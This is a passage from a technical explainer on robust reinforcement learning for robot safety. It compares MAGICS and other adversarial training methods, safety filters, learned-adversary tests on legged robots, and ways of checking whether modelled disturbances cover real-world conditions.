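| Pendulum, A2C | MAGICS | 78.8% | 67.4% | 74.6% |
| | Ablated | 36.4% | 40.6% | 38.2% |
| | Baseline | 59.6% | 58.0% | 53.0% |
| Pendulum, SAC | MAGICS | 66.5% | 63.25% | 80.75% |
| | Ablated | 51.5% | 57.5% | 83.0% |
| | Baseline | 61.25% | 60.25% | 80.25% |
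| Cheetah, A2C | MAGICS | 972 ± 289 | 968 ± 377 | 1,122 ± 137 |
| | Ablated | 316 ± 282 | 285 ± 275 | 326 ± 277 |
| | Baseline | 361 ± 155 | 336 ± 116 | 409 ± 118 |
| Cheetah, SAC | MAGICS | 1,444 ± 143 | 1,459 ± 145 | 1,557 ± 114 |
| | Ablated | 1,218 ± 52 | 1,207 ± 75 | 1,229 ± 52 |
| | Baseline | 990 ± 343 | 1,017 ± 326 | 1,021 ± 322 |

In the A2C pendulum games, the MAGICS controller won 78.8% of games against the disturbance it trained with but only 67.4% against the ablated disturbance. With 500 games per pairing, chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the disturbance it trained with was not the worst one. The convergence theorem would allow this if the more harmful disturbance were very different from the trained one. The controller also won less often against the ablated disturbance in the SAC pendulum games, but the gap was only about three points and could be chance.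 For the cheetah, the two disturbances were almost equally harmful to the MAGICS controller.

The MAGICS controllers did best against 11 of the 12 disturbances and trailed by about two points against the other. For safety, the fairest comparison is how each controller did against its worst opponent, and by that measure MAGICS came first in all four tournaments. With A2C on the pendulum, its lowest win rate was 67.4%, compared with 53.0% for the baseline and 36.4% for the ablated version. In the A2C cheetah games, its lowest average reward was more than twice the highest average reward of either of the other two controllers.

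The disturbance trained by MAGICS was also more harmful than the baseline disturbance to 10 of the 12 controllers. The baseline SAC controller won about 80% of its pendulum games against the disturbance it trained with but only about 60% against the other two, so a team that tested it only against its own disturbance would have overrated it by about 20 percentage points. The same test would have overrated the MAGICS SAC controller by about three points.

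The faster learning rate is probably the main reason the disturbances are stronger. The ablated version keeps that rate, and its disturbance was more harmful than the MAGICS disturbance to 8 of the 12 controllers, though often only slightly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the critic's correction helps the disturbance find new ways to attack. The pendulum results with A2C support this only in part, because the MAGICS disturbance was the most effective of the three against the ablated controller but the least effective against the baseline controller.

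All these figures are too optimistic as worst-case results, because each controller was tested against only three kinds of disturbance, and of these only its own training partner had been trained against it. Wang and colleagues also plot "exploiter" results for the cheetah, but they chose those exploiters from disturbances the rival method had already produced.

### A safety filter that predicts pushes

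A gap between the trained disturbance and the worst one can affect a safety filter at every control step. In April 2026, Oh and colleagues described a filter called a robust Q-CBF. The name comes from control barrier functions, which limit how quickly a robot may approach the edge of its safe set. The filter accepts a control u only if

min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x))

Here Q(x, u, d) is the smaller of the current margin and the safety value of the next state. The engineer chooses β, an increasing function with β(0) = 0 and β(r) no larger than r. If the task policy's control fails the test, the filter looks for the closest control that passes.

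The cart 2 m from a wall and moving at 3 m/s has a value of 0.5. With β(r) = r/2, the next state must have a value of at least 0.25 under a full push. Coasting for a tenth of a second would leave a value of only 0.09, so the filter brakes at about 1.5 m/s² instead of the full 4 m/s².

The main theorem shows that, for the exact safety value, every state in the robust safe set has a control that passes the test, and any control that passes keeps the robot inside the set under every disturbance within the bound. A passing control exists because the best safety controller can keep the next value at V(x) or higher, and β(V(x)) is no larger than V(x). Any passing control keeps the robot inside the set because it leaves the next value at β(V(x)) or higher, and β(V(x)) is never negative inside the set.

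The working filter instead relies on a critic and a trained disturbance network, which takes both the state and the proposed control as input. Oh and colleagues retrained this network against controllers from different stages of several training runs with different random seeds. But the network still learns by lowering the critic's estimate step by step, so it can get stuck at a disturbance that is only locally the worst.

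The proposition about the neural filter is correspondingly narrow. It assumes that, in every state and for every control, the trained disturbance network produces a critic estimate at least as low as that of any network whose weights lie within some distance ρ of its own. A control that passes the test against the trained network then also passes against those nearby networks. This follows directly from the assumption and doesn't cover networks further away. In the one-weight example with θ = 0, ρ could be as large as 2 and the proposition still wouldn't cover the push at 3. The proposition also relies on the critic's estimates, which may be wrong.

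Oh and colleagues acknowledge that neural approximation "precludes direct reliance on the theoretical properties of the exact solution". They recommend checking the finished filter, either by statistical calibration or by simulating the game before the robot acts.

This filter kept the simulated quadruped safe in 100% of 50 trials, compared with 38% for the filter that switches at the last moment and 16% with no filter. It also changed the task policy's commands less and let the robot walk forward, while the switching filter often kept the robot from making progress.

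The same retrained disturbance network generated the pushes on the robot in all three conditions, and the new filter used that network to predict them. The 100% safe rate is good evidence that the filter can handle the pushes it predicts, but it doesn't show much about how the filter would handle pushes that the network failed to find.

A test on a pendulum with two state variables avoided this weakness. Oh and colleagues recorded what each filter did in every state on a grid, then used the grid to calculate the most harmful disturbance against that filter. They started 20 runs near the edge of each filter's safe set, and none failed. Two simpler filters also passed, but the neural filter's safe set was much larger and almost matched the true robust safe set. This calculation isn't possible for the quadruped because the grid would be far too large.

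### How to attack a frozen controller

For a large robot, the best available substitute is to train a new disturbance against the finished controller. An engineer freezes the controller's weights and any filter, and treats them as part of the simulator. Only the disturbance is now learning, so this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem without a changing opponent.

In theory, finding the worst disturbance for a fixed controller is easier than training a safe controller. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker can find the best attack on a fixed policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Finding the best defence is NP-hard in general, so no fast method is likely to exist for every case. But a legged robot has so many possible states that even polynomial time can be far too long. *Who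 Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) similarly finds that, for attacks on a policy's observations, simple rules may miss the strongest attack, while training an attacker can find it in principle but may become intractable when there are too many states.

A practical search has four steps:

1. Fix the limits on the disturbance, including how quickly it can change.
2. Reward the disturbance for causing the failure of interest, such as a fall.
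3. Train it many times, with different random seeds, learning rates and reward settings.
4. Test the most harmful disturbance in new episodes and report how often the controller fails.

The third step can take a lot of computation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trained 100 to 200 adversaries of this kind for each policy and scored the policy by the strongest attack. A policy that does well in ordinary matches can still fail such a test. In a two-player task in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), newly trained exploiters succeeded about 96% of the time against one side's policy and 91% against the other's, even though these were the highest-rated policies the training method had produced.

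*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen-controller test to compare several adversarial training methods on simulated robots. On a running task, the paper's method averaged a reward of 300 against newly trained adversaries, compared with 258 for the original method of Pinto and colleagues. The standard deviations over five seeds were 47 and 50, so the ranking is uncertain.

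The paper's training method discourages the adversary from attacking when the robot is already close to falling. The paper argues that constant knockdowns teach a controller little, and its learning curves support this. So the adversary that is best for training may not produce the worst disturbance, and the final test should use a new adversary even if the training one was very good.

### Attacks on walking robots

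*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough attacks of this kind on walking robots. The first tests used a simple controller that walked the quadruped ANYmal forward at 0.4 m/s on flat ground in simulation. The adversary could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis.

Four standard push tests with the same limits served as a comparison: a constant random push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, maximum pushes in random directions, and a short impact. None of these caused a fall in 1,000 trials, but the learned adversary made the robot fall every time. By the zero-failure formula, 1,000 trials without a fall put the failure rate under random pushes below 0.3%. This bound applies only to random pushes, so it can be correct even if a well-timed sequence of pushes always makes the robot fall.

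One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics also attacked the simple controller, using a joystick to push the robot and alter its steering commands. Each had five minutes, and only three made the robot fall. It lasted 4.0 to 11.5 seconds on average against those three, and 1.4 seconds against a learned adversary that could change its attack only five times a second.

The harder target was a controller that had helped a team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in underground environments. Here the adversary could alter the speed commands by up to 0.5 m/s, add up to 3 degrees of error to the robot's estimate of its tilt, and push its feet with up to 15 newtons. No single type of attack made the robot fall, but every combination of two did.

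An attack that used only commands and tilt errors also worked on the physical robot. As in simulation, it succeeded when the errors were limited to 3 degrees and failed when they were limited to 2. Shi and colleagues measured natural errors of almost 3 degrees while the robot walked on a flat indoor floor, so the attack was plausible.

When the adversary's reward was the negative of the walking controller's reward, it failed to make the robot fall, because a fall ended the episode and the adversary gained more by keeping the robot upright and walking badly. It succeeded once its reward depended on causing a fall. An adversary that gains by avoiding a fall is less of a problem in MAGICS safety training, because the score there comes from the safety margin and not from walking performance.

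Shi and colleagues then retrained the competition controller with the adversary attacking in 5% of cases. New adversaries could no longer make the retrained controller fall, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees, and it followed speed commands about as well as before.

Another experiment showed that fixing one weakness can leave another. A controller was trained mainly against pushes from the front and back, and a new adversary made it fall by pushing it to the left. Retraining fixed this, but the next adversary made it fall to the right. A second round of retraining made it more resistant on both sides. The one-weight example has the same problem, since bracing against a push of 3 makes the robot much weaker against a push of −3.

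In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Random and learned attacks disturbed the robot's sensor readings and motor commands within the same limits. Training penalized the adversary for every step on which it attacked, so it learned to hold its attacks for vulnerable moments, such as the start of a staircase.

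| How the controller trained | Success under random disturbances | Success under the learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| Random disturbances | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Learned attacks | 97.4% | 95.7% |

Training against the learned attacks helped, and the benefit carried over to the physical robot, which climbed the test stairs in 17 of 20 attempts, compared with 9 of 20 after training with random disturbances. The 95.7% still isn't a worst-case success rate, since a different attack could do more harm.

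A single training run tends to find one kind of failure. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park, 2025) searches for many kinds at once by varying the ground under two simulated robots. Its algorithm sorts terrains by the mix of problems they cause, such as stumbling, veering off course or hitting the ground too hard, and keeps the most difficult terrain found for each mix.

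For the two-legged robot Cassie, the search took about eight hours on two graphics cards and produced 930 terrains. One of them showed that Cassie veered to one side on a narrow platform, but only at a particular platform width. A controller trained on hand-made terrains avoided a serious collision in 99.7% of runs on similar terrains, but in only 74.3% on terrains from the search. For ANYmal, the rates were 97.1% and 59.8%. Some of the generated terrains may be impossible for any controller to cross, so these figures may exaggerate the controllers' weaknesses. But retraining on other terrains from the search raised the lower rates to 95.7% for Cassie and 91.4% for ANYmal, so most of the failures were avoidable.

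### What a failed search shows

The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) uses "falsification" to mean the search for a failure. Falsification is easier than proving safety and needs fewer assumptions, because a single fall is enough to show that a controller can fail, and the search doesn't have to cover every possible disturbance.

For the same reason, a search that finds no fall can't prove that the controller is safe. If the most harmful disturbance it finds leaves a margin of 0.2, the true worst-case margin is 0.2 or lower. The exploitability figures for the touchdown game may also understate the worst case, because they come from the strongest opponent available, which may not be the strongest possible.

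Repeating the search helps if different starting points lead to different attacks. In the one-weight example, gradient training against the frozen controller misses the worst push whenever ψ starts between −1.41 and 1.41, which is about 47% of the allowed range. The chance that ten random starts all miss it is about 1 in 2,000. But a disturbance network has thousands of weights, and the region of starting points that leads to the worst attack could be tiny. If it contained one in 10,000 starting points, 200 searches would have only a 2% chance of finding it.

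If 200 independent searches find no failure, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that another search of the same kind has less than a 1.5% chance of finding one. That result is useful, but it doesn't limit how often the robot would fall under an attack that the search can't find.

Trained attackers can also miss attacks that a person could write in one line. *Learning to Contest* (2026) gives an example from outside robotics, where several agents share a resource. The researchers tested a policy by training a defector to take more than its fair share. When competition was intense, a defector that claimed the resource every time did better than the trained one, because the trained one could be deterred. An engineer testing a robot should therefore include simple attacks, such as a constant full push from each direction, alongside the learned ones.

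Shi and colleagues list as a limitation that their method is not guaranteed to find every weakness. To rule out worse attacks, an engineer needs a method that bounds the harm from above, such as the forward-reachable sets in ISAACS or a formal verifier. For the cart at 2 m and 3 m/s under full braking, a search finds that a constant full push leaves a margin of 0.5 m, and the equations of motion show that no allowed push can leave less. For a quadruped, a search can find a harmful disturbance, but no one has a proof that no allowed disturbance is worse.

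## Whether the modelled disturbance covers the real world

A proof of safety in a model carries over to a real robot if the model can reproduce the robot's motion at every time step. That is, for every state x the robot can be in and every control u it can apply there, some allowed disturbance d must make f(x, u, d) equal to the real next state. The disturbance can differ from step to step, and it doesn't have to correspond to a physical push, as long as the robot moves as though an allowed force had pushed it.

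The proof is by induction. If a controller is robustly safe in the model, there is a set S of states that contains no failures, and from any state in S the controller's action keeps the model inside S under every allowed disturbance. If the real robot starts in S, then by the condition its next state is f(x, u, d) for some allowed d, so that state is also in S. The same argument applies to every later step, so the robot never fails.

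Convergence of training plays no part in this proof, and if the condition fails, converged training doesn't restore the guarantee.

Control engineers call this kind of match between a model and a machine conformance. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) distinguishes several versions. The weakest, reachset conformance, requires every output the machine can produce at a given time to be among those the model can produce at that time. The strictest, simulation conformance, requires the model to reproduce the machine's whole sequence of states and outputs.

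Their pendulum example shows the difference. In the model, one nudge moves a resting pendulum to a or −a, and the next reading is the same as the first. A real pendulum that read a and then −a would pass the weak test, because each reading is possible at its own time, but the model can't produce that sequence. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), passing the weak test is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties when the sequence of controls is given. But a safety controller sets its controls in response to what the robot does, so the model must reproduce whole sequences, which the one-step condition ensures.

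### A steeper ramp and a late brake

At 3 m/s, the cart needs 1.5 m to stop if the ramp pushes it at the assumed 1 m/s², but 2.25 m if the ramp pushes at 2 m/s². On the steeper ramp, the model therefore wrongly classifies distances between 1.5 m and 2.25 m as safe. At 2 m, the modelled safety value is 0.5, but the real cart hits the wall at 1 m/s even if it brakes fully from the start.

This error is visible after a single time step. After a tenth of a second of full braking from 3 m/s, the speed should be between 2.6 and 2.7 m/s according to the model, but the cart on the ramp is moving at 2.8 m/s. An engineer with a good speed sensor would notice the difference, but only after running the cart on that ramp.

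If the push stays within 1 m/s² but the brakes respond 0.1 s late, a cart that was coasting travels another 0.305 m and speeds up to 3.1 m/s before it starts to slow. It then needs 1.60 m to stop, for a total of 1.91 m. With both the steeper ramp and the delay, the total is 2.87 m. Together the two errors add 1.37 m, more than the 1.16 m sum of their separate effects, because the ramp also speeds the cart up during the delay.

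### The cost of a larger bound

A designer can cover stronger real-world pushes by assuming a larger disturbance bound, but this shrinks the safe set, as the table shows for the cart at 3 m/s.

| Assumed push, up to | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.125 m |
| 1 m/s² | 1.5 m |
| 2 m/s² | 2.25 m |
| 3 m/s² | 4.5 m |
| 3.5 m/s² | 9 m |
| 3.9 m/s² | 45 m |
| 4 m/s² | The cart may never stop |

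With a disturbance bound of 4 m/s², the cart is safe only if it is already standing still. Above that, the push is stronger than the brakes and the safe set is empty. The filter then has no safe action available, so an engineer who sets the bound very high to be cautious gets no guarantee.

Caution also reduces performance when nothing goes wrong. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022) calculated this loss for linear systems in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*. Their controllers are designed for an adversary that is penalised γ² per unit of squared push, so a smaller γ means a stronger adversary. The performance loss in ordinary conditions grows roughly as 1/γ⁴, so halving γ raises it about sixteenfold. The loss is small for systems that the controller can steer easily in every direction, and large when disturbances can easily excite some motion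 of the system under its ordinary controller.

### What a bounded push can't imitate

Some differences between a robot and its model behave like a push, and a large enough bound covers them. Others need a different model.

| Real departure | Can a bounded push imitate it? | What would cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Tug, wind or slope | Yes, within the bound | A large enough bound |
| Extra load or worn motor | Roughly, if the effect is small | Disturbances on the joints as well as the torso |
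| Delayed commands | Only with a very large bound | Pending commands added to the state |
| Wrong sensor reading | No, the controller reacts to the wrong state | A bound on the sensor error and an earlier reaction |
| Hole or unexpected step | Only if its effect is small | Uncertainty about where and when the feet touch down |
| Harm missing from the failure set | No | A more complete failure set |

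The late brake shows why delay is difficult to model as a disturbance. During the delay, the controller commands 4 m/s² of braking while the cart speeds up at 1 m/s². The model would need a push of 5 m/s² to reproduce this, which would leave the safe set empty. A better model stores the last command as a third state variable. The cart then needs 1.91 m to stop if that command was to coast, but still only 1.5 m if it was to brake fully, because the cart is already slowing. A quadruped with 12 motors would need 12 more state variables for each control step of delay, which a neural network can take as inputs but a grid can't handle.

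Sensor errors can also make the controller fail, even if its model of the motion is correct. If the cart's range sensor reads 20 cm too far, the controller starts full braking at 1.3 m instead of 1.5 m and, under full push, the cart hits the wall at about 1.1 m/s. Braking 20 cm earlier would cover any error up to that size, but it wouldn't help if the sensor froze and kept reporting an open floor.

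Contact with the ground is even harder to model. A 15 kg robot standing on two feet carries about 74 N on each. If one foot steps into a hole, that support disappears, and a model with a flat floor and pushes of up to 50 N can't reproduce the change. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) therefore adds uncertainty to the switch between contact and no contact as well as to the motion itself, and tests this on two robots with three joints each.

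Read strictly, the transfer condition fails for a quadruped even when nobody touches the robot. The state has 36 variables, but a push on the torso is described by at most six numbers, three for the force and three for its turning effect. From any one state and control, the allowed pushes therefore lead to a set of next states with at most six dimensions. A little extra friction in one knee takes the real robot outside that set, and raising the force limit doesn't add any dimensions to it. An engineer could allow a small error in every state variable, but would then have to show that the controller is safe under those errors too.

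In practice, small departures from the modelled disturbance often cause small violations. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists delays, noise and model mismatch as the main differences between its simulator and a physical Unitree G1 humanoid. In simulation, one of the paper's filters was the least cautious design that still kept the robot within its limits. On the real robot, the same filter allowed small violations, mostly during fast movements.

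A departure from the modelled disturbance can also cause a collision. In *LEAP-CBF* (2026), a quadruped had to avoid a small drone. In the model, the drone kept a constant heading and speed, but the real one turned towards the robot at random. In one run with a filter based on worst-case reachability, the robot collided with the drone when it turned into the robot's path. The paper's own filter avoided the collision in the same situation and had the best safety rate overall, with the worst-case filter second.

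### Random variation instead of a worst case

Many robot developers prepare controllers for the real world with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's friction, masses and other properties at random during training. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) explains that the controller then maximises its average return over those variations. An adversary instead looks for the worst case within the bound.

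Suppose the push on the cart changes at random every tenth of a second, anywhere between 0 and 1 m/s². The push averages 0.5 m/s², so the cart usually needs about 1.29 m to stop from 3 m/s. A controller that starts braking 1.4 m from the wall would crash in fewer than 1% of training runs. But a steady push of 1 m/s² is also within the range, and under that push the cart hits the wall every time, at about 0.8 m/s.

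Randomisation can vary anything in the simulator, including delays, sensor noise and the shape of the floor. Adversarial training can do this too, but only if someone gives the adversary control over those properties. Both methods work less well if the range of variation is too wide. Curcio and colleagues warn that very broad randomisation can include situations no controller could survive, which makes training noisier and the controller worse.

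Their own method starts with a small region of starting states, taken from a linear model of the robot, and gradually enlarges it as the controller improves. At each stage it tests the controller on randomly drawn situations and adds any failures to the training set. The final region was about 6 times as large as a mathematically certified one for a cart with a pole, and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. On the physical machines, controllers from the last stage coped better than those from the first. The statistical guarantee applies only to situations that the simulator generates, so the transfer condition is still needed.

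Training with an adversary can help even with differences between simulation and reality that the adversary didn't model. In *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025), a quadrotor learned to avoid obstacles by copying an expert. With ordinary copying, its safety rate fell from 41% in simulation to 25% in the real world. The paper attributes this drop mainly to differences in the quadrotor's dynamics, sensor noise, imperfect motors and obstacle shapes, only some of which resemble a push. When an adversary disturbed the expert's demonstrations, the learned controller was about as safe in reality as in simulation.

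### The tugging test

Wang and colleagues tested MAGICS on a physical Unitree Go2 quadruped. They trained one controller with MAGICS and another with ISAACS, the earlier method, both in simulation with tugs of up to 50 N. Each controller then ran inside a safety filter on the robot while a person tugged it from different angles. The robot stayed up for the full 25 seconds with the MAGICS controller, although the tugs peaked above 120 N, but fell with the ISAACS controller under tugs that peaked below 120 N.

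Wang and colleagues plot the tugging force over time for each controller, but they don't report how many runs they did. If they ran each controller once, the result is weak evidence that the controllers differ. Even if both controllers fell in half of all runs, there would be a 25% chance of seeing no fall with the first and a fall with the second. One run without a fall is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 95%.

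Surviving a tug of 120 N is still evidence of robustness, but no theorem guaranteed it. The MAGICS theorem is about network weights. The transfer proof requires every disturbance to be within the 50 N bound, which this tug exceeds. Even if Wang and colleagues had proved that the controller was safe against every push up to 50 N, the proof would not have covered stronger ones.

A robot can withstand such tugs because a peak lasts only a moment, while the worst case in the model can last forever. Suppose the cart starts full braking 1.5 m from the wall at 3 m/s, and a push of 3 m/s², three times the assumed limit, lasts a tenth of a second. The cart needs only 1.35 m to stop, while a steady push at the limit of 1 m/s² would use all 1.5 m. To compare a tug with the training bound, an engineer therefore needs its duration, direction and timing as well as its peak.

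The robot itself may also account for some of the robustness. When Nguyen and colleagues tugged the same model of robot in their gameplay filter tests, it also stayed up under its built-in walking controller in every run where the tugs were within 50 N. A convincing comparison would need a machine that applies the same recorded forces to the robot under each controller, in many runs at each strength.

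### A jump and a slippery floor

A more difficult physical test, from September 2026, had a Go2 jump across a 25 cm gap. *Winning a Won Game* trained its filters against forces of up to 30 N on the torso, partly to reduce the effect of the sim-to-real gap. The table gives results from 1,000 simulated episodes per filter, in which a trained adversary chose the forces.

| What the filter was designed to do | Avoided failure | Reached the far side | Crossed and stayed safe |
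|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Reach the far side safely | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Reach it safely and stay safe there | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The best filter still failed in about 13% of simulated episodes, even though the forces stayed within the bound. The sim-to-real gap therefore can't explain these failures. As in the touchdown game, the causes could be imperfect networks or starting states from which no controller could succeed.

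The paper shows a successful jump on the physical robot but doesn't give the number of attempts, so we know the behaviour can transfer but not how often it does. The torso forces also don't represent one of the most likely real errors, a mistake in the scan of the ground's height that the robot relies on. If the scan puts the edge of the gap 3 cm away from its true position, the robot may misplace its feet even though nothing has pushed it.

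*One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) reports a larger hardware test on a different problem, keeping a Unitree Go1 quadruped from hitting obstacles. It models the robot as a simple car with three state variables, two for position and one for heading, and adds a disturbance to the rate of change of each. This model can't represent a fall, but a large enough bound on the disturbance can cover any error in the motion of its three variables. In the 36-variable model, enlarging the bound isn't enough to cover a push on the torso.

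Their filter also estimates the disturbance bound while the robot runs. It compares the robot's actual position with the position the car model predicted, and sets the bound from the average recent error plus two standard deviations. A neural network then takes this bound, the robot's state and a laser scan of the surroundings, and estimates the safety value. They trained the network on grid solutions for 1,000 random environments.

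Five navigation controllers were each tested in an obstacle course, ten times on a normal floor and ten times with an oil-soaked tarp before the first obstacle. The table adds up the results, and the runs not counted there timed out.

| Floor | No filter: successes | No filter: collisions | With filter: successes | With filter: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19 of 50 | 31 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
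| Slippery | 2 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

One of the five controllers came with its own learned safety system, which could not adjust to the floor. With that system, the controller succeeded in 9 of 10 runs on the normal floor but only 2 of 10 on the slippery one. With the new filter, it succeeded in all 10 runs on the normal floor and 8 of 10 on the slippery one.

Lin and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions partly to disturbances that exceeded the estimated bound and to the lag in updating the estimate. Each error measurement covers two seconds of motion, so a robot moving at 1 m/s can travel 2 m across the oil before any measurement reflects the oil alone. The filter estimates the bound only from past steps, so the bound may not cover the next step, as the transfer condition requires.

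Large disturbance estimates made the safe set so small in cluttered places that the robot could stall. To get through narrow corridors, Lin and colleagues made the filter less cautious. They ignored laser readings outside a forward cone and did not subtract the usual 49 cm from the network's estimate to correct for its errors.

### Measuring the gap from data

An engineer can measure a bound instead of guessing one. Suppose the cart makes 299 runs at a site, and the strongest push in any of them is 1.2 m/s². By the zero-failure formula, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar runs will have a stronger push. A controller that is robustly safe for pushes up to 1.2 m/s² should then crash in fewer than 1% of runs, if the rest of the model is right. This limits the failure rate but doesn't guarantee safety in the worst case, because a stronger push is still possible.

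It matters whether the disturbance bound covers a share of runs or a share of time steps. If it covers 99.9% of steps, and the steps are independent, a robot that acts 50 times a second has a 95% chance of meeting a disturbance outside the bound at least once in a minute. The robot may stay safe when that happens, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff automate the measurement. They start with an ordinary model and recorded movements of the machine, then calculate small uncertainty sets that let the model reproduce every recording. They also bound the probability that a new movement falls outside the model. They tested the method on two simulated systems and on data from an industrial robot. The method assumes that new movements come from the same source as the recordings and that the model's equations are smooth, so it does not cover a foot hitting the ground.

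After a design change, a model may no longer match the machine. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) suggest enlarging the uncertainty sets immediately after a change and recalibrating them once new measurements are available, which they demonstrated on a test bench for car brakes. They also proved that conformant models of separate parts form a conformant model of the whole machine, so a manufacturer can measure the parts separately. But in practice, the researchers can check conformance only on a finite number of test cases.

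Other methods update the bound during operation. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) found far larger model errors on a physical robot arm than in simulation. A filter that ignored these errors let the arm cross its safety boundary. Adding an estimate of the disturbance helped, but the arm still crossed because the estimate was sometimes wrong. The paper therefore adds an allowance for the estimate's error and adjusts it as the arm moves, aiming for 90% confidence. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) certifies a margin with statistical tests that remain valid however often the engineer checks them. The tests don't require a known disturbance distribution, earlier calibration data or independent samples.

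Two further studies let the bound vary with the state and the control, so that the robot has to be cautious only where the model is poor. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, compare a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator at closely spaced states and controls, and fit a neural network whose output stays above every difference they find. To extend the bound to the points in between, they assume a limit on how fast the difference can change, which they estimate from data.

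The allowance for points between the samples can be large. For a wheeled robot that can move at most 0.3 m along either axis in one time step, the fitted bound for that step was at most 0.11 m at the sampled points. The paper's formula adds about 0.2 m for the points in between, even though the samples were only about a centimetre apart. Sampling this densely is possible with two state variables, but not with 36.

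Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap extend the method to simulators with random noise in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026). A controller from their earlier method, which ignored the noise, collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from one starting position. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. Its formal guarantee is weaker than that result suggests, because it covers only the average next state, and single runs can stray further. The guarantee also assumes a limit on the variance of the noise.

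Both studies measure the gap between a mathematical model and a simulator, and assume that the simulator is close to reality. Sangeerth and colleagues leave measurements on real robots for future work.
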